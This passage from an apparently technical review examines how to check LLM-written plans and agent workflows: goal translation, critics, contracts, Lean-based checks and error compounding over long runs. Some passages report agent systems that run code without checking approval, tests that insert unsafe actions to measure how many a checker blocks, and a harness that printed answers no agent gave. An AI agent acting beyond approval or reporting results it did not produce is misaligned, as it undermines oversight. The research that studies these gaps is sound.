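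Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4o's 24.8%, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. The repair loop explains little of the improvement, since 93.2% of GPT-5.5's first drafts and 96.7% of Opus 4.7's were already equivalent to the reference.

A worked example can also raise the match rate by showing the model the benchmark's writing conventions. On the other AutoPlanBench domains, one example raised GPT-5.5's rate from 66.7% to 98.3%. It seems unlikely that the model had misunderstood a third of the tasks and that a single example corrected nearly all of those misunderstandings.

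The problems with time and numbers all have a quantity to optimise, and the structural comparison requires exactly the same expression for it, so harmless mismatches are likely. The 6.7% for these problems is therefore not an estimate of how many were faithful, and no equivalence test is available for those domains. But some of the mismatches were real errors. One description asked for a planetary rover to collect a soil sample while minimising recharges. The model wrote the sampling goal but left out the minimisation, and the critic accepted the result.

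These figures may be too high for ordinary requests. The AutoPlanBench descriptions came from templates that turned the reference files into English, so they already list the objects and facts that the model has to write, which people rarely do when they ask for something. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used informal goals from video game testers and reports considerable progress, but some translations failed because the language was ambiguous or because the domain file couldn't express what the tester wanted.

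### How reliable was the critic?

Of the five acceptance tests, only the critic reads the description, so only it could detect a missing reminder for Corbin. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, chosen to cover both classical problems and problems with time and numbers. They judged whether each problem was faithful to the description, without requiring it to match the reference.

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful |
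|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 3 |
| Reject | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the human judgement in 13 of 24 cases, fewer than the 17 it would have matched by accepting everything. The problems it accepted were only slightly more likely to be faithful than those it rejected (9 of 12, compared with 8 of 12).

The sample is too small to show how good the critic is. If the 24 cases had been chosen at random, 13 agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 35% to 72%. They weren't, so even that range may not apply to the critic's ordinary work. The audit does show that both kinds of error occur. In one case, the critic rejected a correct problem because a crate was both "clear" and on top of another crate. The critic treated this as a contradiction, but in that domain "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

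The audit covers only GPT-4.1-mini. There is no similar audit of the stronger models, but there is a hint from GPT-5.5's run without a worked example, in which the system accepted all 59 Planetarium problems, including four that weren't equivalent to the reference.

A critic can still be useful if its errors have limited consequences. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concludes that LLMs can flag specifications for a person to review but are not reliable enough to make the final decision.

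### Running the plan in a separate environment

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, accept any encoding whose plan works, rather than comparing encodings. Their agent writes both the domain file and the problem file from a description, and a planner uses them to produce a plan. The researchers then run the plan in a simulated environment that the agent never saw. The plan succeeds if every action is possible there and the final state meets the task's goal. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the files are equivalent to a reference.

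With the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%). In nine other cases, the planner found a plan that then failed in the environment. In one domain, the robot moves rings between pegs, and the files sometimes allowed it to take a ring from underneath another. The description doesn't mention that this is impossible, presumably because any reader would know.

An LLM critic caught many of these errors before the final test. It saw the description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so that the way they were written wouldn't influence it. Without the critic, 28 plans failed in the environment instead of nine. This comparison is better evidence for critics than the audit by Rosa and colleagues because it measures the effect on results, although Laule and colleagues ran each problem only once.

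The method needs an environment that someone has already built with a correct goal in it. For the invoice plan, the nearest equivalent would be a simulated firm in which someone has marked the customers who should get a reminder. To mark them, that person would have to know what the owner means by "overdue".

### Translating the goal back into prose

Most owners can read English but not PDDL. NormCode's plain-English version of a plan labels the output, action and input of each step. The filter step of the faulty invoice plan might read "(OUTPUT) overdue invoices (ACTION) keep the invoices issued more than 30 days ago (INPUT) unpaid invoices". Guan and colleagues don't test whether readers of this version find mistakes.

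If a language model is given the request when it translates the specification into English, it may describe what the specification ought to mean instead of what it does mean. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having one model translate the specification without being given the request, and another compare the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list. According to the first model's translation, the specification keeps everything except the last element, and the second model flagged the difference.

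The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Each score is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language, while the two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. When the translating model could also see the request, the share of wrong specifications that the two-step method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, which supports the argument for hiding the request from that model.

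Part of this advantage, however, came from a list of harmless rewordings in the prompt. The two-step method scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single model given the same list, mostly because it rejected fewer faithful specifications. In the language Lean, it caught fewer wrong ones (88.4% against 95.9%). The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well in a single step, although Amster and colleagues tested it only on a variant in which the judge also sees the formal text. In an earlier study they cite, *Mathesis*, translating back did worse than showing a model both texts.

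Every specification was a single contract or theorem, short enough to take in at once. Amster and colleagues did not test artifacts whose meaning lies in their structure, which would include most agent plans. In the miswired invoice plan, for example, every step reads correctly by itself, and the reader has to notice that the grouping step uses the wrong list.

### Do people notice wrong specifications?

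Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 cases and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time.

Participants usually approved both the valid specifications and those that allowed the robot to lose, which are the ones a review most needs to catch. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

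Cases were presented as formulas, English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. This is discouraging for prose versions of plans, but the English in this experiment was a symbol-by-symbol translation with indented blocks. The task was also harder than reading one sentence about invoices, because participants had to imagine every route the robot might take. A bookkeeper would probably do better at checking "issued more than 30 days ago", though the tendency to approve could still affect a review of 50 steps that all look reasonable.

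Reading a specification seems easier than writing one. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people made many mistakes translating English into temporal logic but did well translating temporal logic into English. Users who write their own formulas have little protection, since a tool will "blindly apply" a property they have misunderstood, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) puts it.

### Asking about examples

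An owner could also judge particular cases instead of reading a specification. Lahiri (2026) argues for this in *Intent Formalization*, as part of a broader research programme on turning what users informally want into specifications that a program can check. These range from a few tests to complete formal descriptions. Lahiri considers validating the specifications the main bottleneck, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

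Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both readings fit the request, and the user can identify the intended one by looking at the two results.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, does this systematically:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request.
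2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user one such input with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

In the invoice case, one candidate would count days from the due date and another from the issue date. When the plan runs on 5 April, they give different results for the invoice issued on 1 March with 30 days to pay. The system could ask the owner whether that customer should get a reminder. The answer decides between the candidates, and the owner doesn't have to read either.

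In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also relies on differences between the candidates. If every candidate counts from the issue date, they all give the same result for the 1 March invoice, and the system never checks that case with the user.

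Examples can test a single specification too. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. To measure completeness, a program takes a correct example, changes the output and tests whether the specification accepts the changed output. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The same test would expose the missing reminder for Corbin if someone supplied an example in which both customers get a reminder, because the goal would still hold after the program removed Corbin's.

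### Asking questions in words

A system can ask, "Do you count from the due date or the issue date?" This is quicker than searching for examples, but the system first has to detect that the request is ambiguous. Some designs discourage checking for ambiguity. Rosa and colleagues instructed their critic to prefer acceptance when a problem matches one reasonable reading of the description. That avoids pointless rejections in a benchmark, but in the invoice case it would approve a plan that counts from either date, regardless of which one the owner meant.

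*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a sentence in natural language doesn't always correspond to a single formal concept. But a system that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome to use, so Lahiri lists choosing what to clarify as an open problem. A sensible rule would be to ask when the readings lead to different actions and a mistake would have serious consequences. If both readings of "overdue" classify every current invoice the same way, the system can postpone the question.

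### Comparing independent formalizations

Another approach is to formalize the request twice and compare the results. Amster and colleagues describe a system by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett that formalizes a statute, translates the result back into English and formalizes it again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions agree. If they don't, at least one translation went wrong or the text allows more than one reading, and both are good reasons to consult a person.

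Agreement between two models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose each model misreads 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, both misread the same request only 1% of the time. But if certain wordings mislead both models, they could make the same mistake on up to 10% of requests, and comparing their outputs would catch none of those mistakes. Models with similar training data are likely to share some misreadings. Using less similar models, or a person and a model, should reduce this overlap.

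The goal should also be independent of the plan. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) finds that LLMs struggle to distinguish a specification that fits the requirement from one that only fits a faulty program. A model that sees the faulty invoice plan before writing the goal may likewise write a goal that the plan satisfies. It seems safer to write the goal first, from the request alone.

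### The step that stays informal

All these methods compare one text with another, except where a person answers a question or approves a text. Even a perfect translation of the request would omit whatever the owner left out. The owner presumably doesn't want to send a reminder to a customer who is disputing the invoice, but the request doesn't mention disputes. If a sentence about disputes were added, someone would still have to judge whether the request covers everything the owner wants.

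More computation can't remove this step, because a sound check needs the owner's intention as an input and only the owner can supply it. The owner may also not have an intention for every case. Someone who has never thought about disputed invoices has to decide how to handle them when asked, and until then a specification has no right answer to match.

The methods do make the owner's part easier, because deciding whether one customer should get a reminder takes only knowledge of the business, while judging a PDDL goal also takes knowledge of logic. The firm can also reuse the answers, at least until its payment terms change.

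## What can be proved about steps that a language model performs?

Even with the right formal goal, a proof that a plan reaches it depends on what each step does. If a step runs a script, the script's code determines what the step does. But nobody can work out from a prompt exactly what a language model will write. A proof about a step in which the model drafts text therefore needs either an assumption about the model or code around the model that enforces the result.

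### Chaining contracts through the invoice plan

A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before a step runs, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) traces the idea to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 work. Bertrand Meyer later brought it into software development under the name "program contract".

The usual notation is {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if C starts in a state where P is true, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end (Dai et al., 2025, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*). Two steps fit together if the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition. For example, {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together imply {P} A; B {R}.

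The invoice plan could have these contracts:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The accounting system is online | The list holds every unpaid invoice |
| Filter | The list holds every unpaid invoice | The list holds exactly the unpaid invoices more than 30 days overdue |
| Group | The list holds exactly the unpaid invoices more than 30 days overdue | Each customer with such an invoice appears once, with all of them |
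| Draft | Each customer with such an invoice appears once, with all of them | Each of these customers has one draft with the correct total |
| Send | Each of these customers has one draft with the correct total; the mail server is up | Each of these customers has a reminder, and nobody else does |

A checker goes through the steps in order, collects the postconditions and tests whether each new precondition follows from them. No step makes the mail server available, so its availability has to be an assumption about the starting state, and the server has to stay available until the last step.

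Contracts catch the miswired grouping step, which type matching missed. That step receives all the unpaid invoices, and an unpaid invoice isn't necessarily more than 30 days overdue. Contracts also catch the faulty twin, because its filter only ensures that the invoices were issued more than 30 days ago.

However, the twin fails only because the grouping step's contract includes the due date. It would pass if that contract required only a list of invoices. As with types, it would also pass if the model that misread the request wrote the contracts.

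### Enforcing a contract around the model

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, point out that the postcondition of an LLM call is guaranteed to hold only where the program checks it, never by construction.

A check on the model's output can support a proof. Suppose the drafting step tests whether each draft contains the correct total, and calls the model again if it doesn't. This step satisfies {P} C {Q} however often the model gets the total wrong, because the definition only covers runs that finish, and the step finishes only when every draft has passed. The model's reliability affects how long this takes. If the model never produced a draft that passed, the step would run forever, or abort if someone had set a limit on attempts.

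*ToolGate* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for single tool calls. The system checks the tool's actual result against the postcondition and updates its trusted record of the state only if the result is valid. The method is limited to properties that a program can test, such as whether a total is correct, which excludes properties like politeness.

Real systems often check the wrong things. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. One LLM agent derived the contract, or set of constraints, that each call needed from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code. Another extracted the contract that the code implemented. About 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, but 63% of the constraints derived by the first agent were unmet, and only 5.3% of the calls satisfied their whole contract. For example, the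 coding agent Codewhale checked whether a reply contained code before running it, but not whether anyone had approved running it.

The 63% figure depends on how demanding the expected contracts were, although human reviewers checked them. The tests on running systems are stronger evidence. Of 60 ways the gaps might cause harm, 38 worked in these tests, and enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

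A proof that an action satisfies its contract also covers only the conditions written in that contract. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a model proposes actions, and a small program checks each action's contract in Lean before allowing it. In a test on an isolated file system, this blocked 67% of deliberately inserted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. The unsafe actions that got through exposed gaps in the declared conditions. Koomullil therefore claims only "computational verification", meaning that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, and does not attempt to prove claims such as "this diagnosis is correct".

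### Lean4Agent's three layers

Wang and colleagues try to check contracts before the run, when there are no outputs to test. Their system, Lean4Agent, has three layers built on Lean.

The first layer checks structure. For instance, it can detect that the merging step can't read the results that four parallel searches saved, because no step gathers them.

The second layer checks contracts. A language model reads each step's instruction and writes preconditions and postconditions as predicates, which are properties that are either true or false. Lean then tests whether the earlier steps supply what each step needs. There are three kinds of predicate:

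- Variable-level predicates describe a value. In one faulty workflow, a step expects the fields "passages" and "summary", but the step before it produces "snippets".
- Information-level predicates describe what a step can see. In one workflow for fixing software, every step starts a fresh conversation, so the step that verifies the fix has no details of what the fix was.
- Graph-level predicates describe the workflow as a whole. One requires a software workflow to test its fix before submitting it. Another requires a workflow for multiple-choice questions to keep its judgement of one option from influencing the next.

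The third layer checks the trace after a run to find which postconditions held. Lean evaluates the simple predicates, and Python scripts handle others, such as whether a web address works. An LLM judges the rest. In the workflows from the main experiment, 158 of 1,460 predicates needed the LLM.

### "Can" is weaker than "will"

The second layer relies on an assumption called LLMExec. If a step runs in a context that satisfies its preconditions, then the execution "can produce a context satisfying its postconditions". In symbols, with Π for the context before step s and Π′ for the context after it:

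Π ⊨ pre(s) ⇒ there is a Π′ = LLM(s, Π) such that Π′ ⊨ post(s)

A statement in Hoare's notation applies to every run that finishes, whereas LLMExec requires only that a good result is possible. A model that states the right total in one draft out of a hundred satisfies LLMExec. Chaining five such steps shows that the plan has a possible run in which every contract holds, but not how likely that run is.

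Replacing "there is" with "every" would give a much stronger guarantee, but the assumption would then be false for any model that sometimes makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues defend LLMExec by observing that LLMs usually do short tasks well, which is a claim about probability, and the formula does not include probabilities. The formula would be more informative with a probability for each step, though small error rates accumulate over a long plan.

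The Lean version is weaker still. It states that if the preconditions hold, some state exists in which the postconditions hold, and it doesn't mention the model's output. For the drafting step, it holds as long as a reminder with the correct total could exist.

As printed, this axiom also applies to impossible contracts. If someone declared that a step's output is both empty and not empty, the axiom would imply that such an output exists, and Lean can derive any statement from a contradiction. This probably does no harm in practice. The final theorem in the paper's worked example doesn't appear to use the axiom, because Lean runs a program that looks up each precondition among the facts established so far. But the list of facts only grows, so a check of this kind would miss the plan that sends the same draft twice, which VAL rejects because the first "send" deletes the draft.

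Wang and colleagues claim only that a workflow that passes the check is self-contained with respect to the stated predicates and assumptions. They add that a workflow may still produce correct answers if it fails.

### When the contract holds but the task fails

Even a model that always fulfilled its contracts could fail, because the contracts can require very little. In the worked example, the step that verifies a software fix has five postconditions. Four are markers that describe the step's role, and Lean4Agent doesn't test them during a run. The fifth requires only that the evidence of verification be a non-empty string, so a report that every test failed would satisfy it.

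In one of the runs, Lean marked the postcondition as satisfied while two tests were still failing. The third layer detected the failure only because it also had the benchmark's test results.

### Do workflows that pass do better?

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, the researchers randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five models then ran these workflows on 50 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, each of which would typically take an engineer more than an hour, and on 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench.

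| Model | Software, passing | Software, failing | Papers, passing | Papers, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.67% | 50.00% | 32.00% | 20.33% |
| GLM-5 | 58.00% | 50.67% | 37.33% | 25.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.33% | 46.00% | 36.00% | 28.33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.00% | 32.67% | 35.67% | 27.33% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.33% | 38.00% | 42.00% | 36.67% |
| Average | 58.27% | 43.47% | 36.60% | 27.53% |

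The workflows that passed the check did better in all ten comparisons, so passing predicts success. But the workflows that passed still failed on about 42% of the software tasks and 63% of the questions, and the rejected workflows solved a substantial share of both.

The benefit to a user is smaller than the gap between the groups, because some workflows chosen without the check would have passed it. Of 40 workflows for the paper questions, 19 passed. If the three workflows in each group are typical, picking a workflow at random would give about 31.8% correct answers, and picking one that passed would give 36.6%.

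Three workflows per group is a small sample. Wang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 10.0 to 19.6 percentage points for the software gap and 5.7 to 13.1 for the paper gap. They resampled paired results to get these intervals, which seems to account for chance in the choice of tasks but not in the choice of workflows. Using five models doesn't make the sample of workflows larger, since all five ran the same six. If the check had nothing to do with quality, the three workflows that passed would still be the best three of the six one time in 20. The paper mostly gives group averages, so one very bad workflow could also explain much of a gap.

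A further experiment makes it less likely that the difference is due to chance. GPT-5.4 wrote 40 new workflows for the paper questions, and the researchers again drew three from each group. When GLM-5 ran them, the passing group scored 40.67% and the failing group 29.00%. The passing group has thus scored higher in all three separate draws of six workflows. The difference is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

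Repairs give better evidence that the detected faults matter, because they compare the same workflow with and without the fault. When the researchers gave each step of one rejected software workflow the earlier conversation, success rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. In a rejected paper workflow, the final step received a verdict on each option without the reasons. Passing on the reasons raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. The researchers repaired only two workflows, but the gains are large and the explanation is plausible.

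### Rules and annotations

Much of the checking goes beyond chaining contracts from step to step. When Wang and colleagues removed the graph-level predicates, the number of rejected paper workflows fell from 21 to 8 out of 40, so most rejections depended on rules about how a good workflow for this kind of task should look. Such rules can be valuable, but they are closer to design advice than to Hoare logic, and someone would have to write new ones for sending invoice reminders. The experiment doesn't show how much the graph-level rules contribute to the gap in success.

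A language model wrote the contracts, so the researchers checked all 1,460 predicates in the 12 main workflows by hand. They found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Thirty-four were conditions on variables, mostly preconditions, that were too permissive. Such errors can let a bad workflow pass, but correcting all 36 changed no verdict. However, the researchers compared the predicates with the workflow's intended meaning, and an accurate predicate can still require only a non-empty string.

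### Revising a workflow after a failed run

LeanEvolve, a companion method, uses the third layer's findings to revise workflows that passed the second layer but then failed on a task. An LLM receives the suspect step and the violated predicates, then rewrites that part of the workflow. On the software tasks, LeanEvolve has a second mode in which an LLM rewrites the workflow without formal guidance.

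Together, the two modes raised average success on the software tasks by 7.47 percentage points, from 58.27% to about 65.7%. Without the unguided mode, the gain was 5.07 points. The system reran each revised workflow on the same task after seeing the test results. Because the models' output varies, a second attempt with the original workflow might also have solved some tasks. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

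The test on paper questions is fairer because both methods got another attempt. On 20 questions that the workflows first answered incorrectly, guided revision fixed about 22% of the failures and unguided revision about 15%. Knowing which step to change seems to help, though the sample is small.

### Testing a compiled workflow against its source

Lean4Agent checks whether a workflow's parts fit together. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a compiled workflow does what its source text allows. Its compiler, ARTIC, turns written instructions into steps that declare which intermediate results they read and write.

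They aim for observational refinement, which means that whenever the two versions start from matching states, every observable result of the compiled workflow must match some result that the source allows. The compiled version need not reproduce every reading of a vague text. If a firm's only instruction is "chase old invoices", a version that counts from either date could satisfy the requirement.

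ARTIC approximates this property with paired dry runs:

1. It extracts the conditions on which the workflow's decisions depend.
2. It constructs test cases, including some where changing one condition should change the result.
3. LLMs simulate the source text and the compiled workflow separately on each case, without seeing a correct answer.
4. It compares the two simulations and sends any disagreement back to the compiler.

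In a medical example, the source accepted referrals only from certain people, but the compiled workflow checked only that a referral existed. A test case with a referral from someone else exposed the difference. Similarly, a dry run on the invoice issued on 1 March could expose the faulty twin if the source used the word "overdue" and the compiler introduced the mistake. The dry run would miss the mistake if the source already contained it, or if both simulations misread "overdue".

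The definition covers every starting state, but the dry runs test only some of them and compare a model's predictions instead of real executions. Xu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the whole is faithful if each part is faithful and the division into parts is faithful. LLMs judge whether those conditions hold, so applying the proof still depends on their judgement.

On 488 tasks from 11 domains, ARTIC's workflows succeeded 82–85% of the time on average, depending on the model that ran them. Agents given the original text succeeded 46–62% of the time. A coding agent that turned the text directly into Python reached 72–73%, so more than half of the improvement did not require ARTIC's checks.

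Removing the dry runs lowered success in the medical domain from 88% to 80%, a difference of two cases out of 25. When each medical case was run ten times, the compiled workflow succeeded every time in about 72% of cases, and the original text in 16%. Requiring success on all ten runs comes closer to measuring how reliably a workflow will succeed, rather than just whether it can.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their compiler doesn't supply good judgement. In one procedure, the agent must decide whether a mismatch in a company's details is a typing error or a sign of invented information. ARTIC can give the model the right details at the right moment, but the answer still depends on the model, and success in that domain was only 62–64%.

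### Compiling the order and leaving the judgement

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) compiles skills, which are reusable written procedures for agents. A model extracts the requirements from a skill and arranges them in a typed graph. After the graph is validated, fixed rules turn it into a program that controls the order of the steps and calls a model where the skill requires judgement.

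One skill, for example, forbids sending patient data to an outside company before checking that a suitable agreement is in place. The compiled program can make the sending step reachable only through that check. But a model still decides whether a text contains patient data, and if it is wrong, the program will take the wrong branch.

The researchers tested 11 skills for work such as privacy compliance and clinical reporting with four models. Agents that read the original skills satisfied 26.2–54.0% of the applicable requirements on average. All four models scored 100% with programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, and 96.4–100% with programs compiled by two other models.

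GPT-5 drafted the list of requirements, domain experts revised it, and GPT-5 then judged whether each requirement was met. Only about 84% of the requirements were built into the structure of the Opus-compiled programs, and the rest were instructions that the running model could have ignored. The perfect score on 33 tasks therefore doesn't prove that future runs will comply.

An agent can also follow a procedure without completing its task. On SkillsBench, a separate benchmark of 87 tasks, compilation raised the average share of checks passed by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points, depending on the model. GLM-5.2, which had scored 100% on following the compliance skills, gained the least.

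Dantanarayana and colleagues state that passing SIGIL's validation means only that the validator found no unresolved problem. Passing doesn't prove that the compiler interpreted the whole skill correctly or preserved its meaning, that an outside tool will work when the program calls it, or that the model's answer will be right.

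## Why does a correct plan still fail when it runs?

Suppose the owner has reviewed the invoice plan, the filter counts from the due date and the contracts fit together. The run can still fail in four ways:

- A model makes a mistake. The drafting model swaps two digits, and a customer who owes €1,540 gets a reminder for €1,450.
- A tool fails or returns something unexpected. After an update, the accounting system returns invoices 100 at a time, and the loading step receives only the first 100.
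- A resource is missing. The password for the firm's email account expired yesterday.
- The world changes after planning. The owner approves the drafts the next morning, but Acme paid overnight.

An expired password produces an error message, which the program running the plan can act on. The other three problems may produce no error message, in which case every step finishes and the run looks successful.

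The program that runs a team of agents can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs in which a team of agents tried to answer research questions. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the program then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

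### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the run, then the probability that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that this probability falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls below half |
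|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

The invoice plan has only five steps, but the drafting step calls the model once per customer. With 100 overdue customers and drafts that are right 99% of the time, all 100 are right in only 37% of runs. That may be tolerable, because the average run has just one wrong draft. An owner who accepts at most one wrong reminder would be satisfied with about 74% of runs.

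### When errors are not independent

Even if each step succeeds 99% of the time, the success rate of the whole run depends on whether failures occur together. Suppose an agent writes a batch of 100 drafts each day from accounting data. If the data is garbled on one day in 100, making every draft wrong that day, and all drafts are right on other days, then 99% of drafts are right and 99% of batches are entirely correct. If instead exactly one draft in every batch is wrong, 99% of drafts are still right, but no batch is entirely correct.

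Detecting errors and retrying can help a lot. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong drafts and never rejects a right one, and the system makes one new attempt after each rejection. The probability that a draft ends up right is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%, and the chance that all 100 are right rises from 37% to about 90%. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. If something in a customer's record misleads the model every time, the retry will repeat the mistake.

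The evidence on how real agents depart from the formula is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long (0.758⁴), but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents that tend to stick with a wrong call or hypothesis once they have made it. However, average success across the ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to about 34%. This comparison is rough because it averages models with different success rates, but it suggests that success doesn't always fall faster than the formula predicts.

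Persistence also can't explain everything. It lowers success only where the agent could have recovered, because once one error has ruined the run, further errors make no difference. Longer tasks may simply contain harder steps, as Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Residual*. They propose testing the same agent on each stage of a long task separately, using those results to predict its success on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. However, a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

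### Measuring execution alone

Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives one word of the plan, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

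The error rate rose as the run went on, though. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all of these correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone explains part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models lost little accuracy from length alone but still did worse when the record contained mistakes. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

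Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning. This supports designs like NormCode's, in which each step receives only its declared inputs. If the previous customer's reminder isn't in the drafting model's context, a mistake in it can't influence the next reminder.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent has far more actions to choose from and more ways to go wrong.

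### Measurements on newer models

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on carrying out complete arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some of the models are very small, but Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, also lost more than 55 percentage points. If the error rate per step were constant, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply less than 0.02% at 95. The measured accuracy is much higher, probably because the models and procedures have very different error rates and the reliable combinations raise the average.

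*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. Each call depends on earlier ones, and one wrong digit anywhere ruins the answer. If each call were right 99% of the time, about 14% of runs would succeed. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were right. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers had aborted them during development. Of all 105 runs, 20% succeeded.

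The errors in this experiment were not independent. Seven runs skipped the same stretch of the calculation, rounds 40 to 47 of 64. When a language model also did the arithmetic, a majority vote over three attempts fixed most slips, but it didn't help when the model controlling the run passed on the wrong number.

Benchmarks of the newest models mostly measure planning and execution together. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best pass rate, 45.9%. Its average score was 77.4%, so it apparently completed much of the work on many tasks it failed. Similarly, in *ClawForge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 45.3% of command-line workflows but had a partial score of 0.79 out of 1.

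### Tests that the planner writes

A check during the run can catch a mistake before later steps build on it, whereas Lean4Agent examines the trace only afterwards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, have the planner write these checks in advance. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

1. The planner splits the task into subtasks and writes tests for each one's output. A test is either Python code or an instruction to an LLM judge.
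2. An executor, usually a cheaper model, carries out one subtask without seeing the overall task.
3. If any test fails, the executor receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in total.
4. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and execution starts again from the beginning. By default, the system stops after five rounds.

In the invoice plan, a test of the total in each draft would catch the swapped digits.

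The researchers compared VeriMAP with two systems of the same kind, one without checks and one in which an LLM judges each output against the subtask's instruction. GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and GPT-4o-mini carried them out. The last column shows GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools.

| Benchmark | No checks | General LLM check | VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several documents) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
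| HumanEval (programming) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
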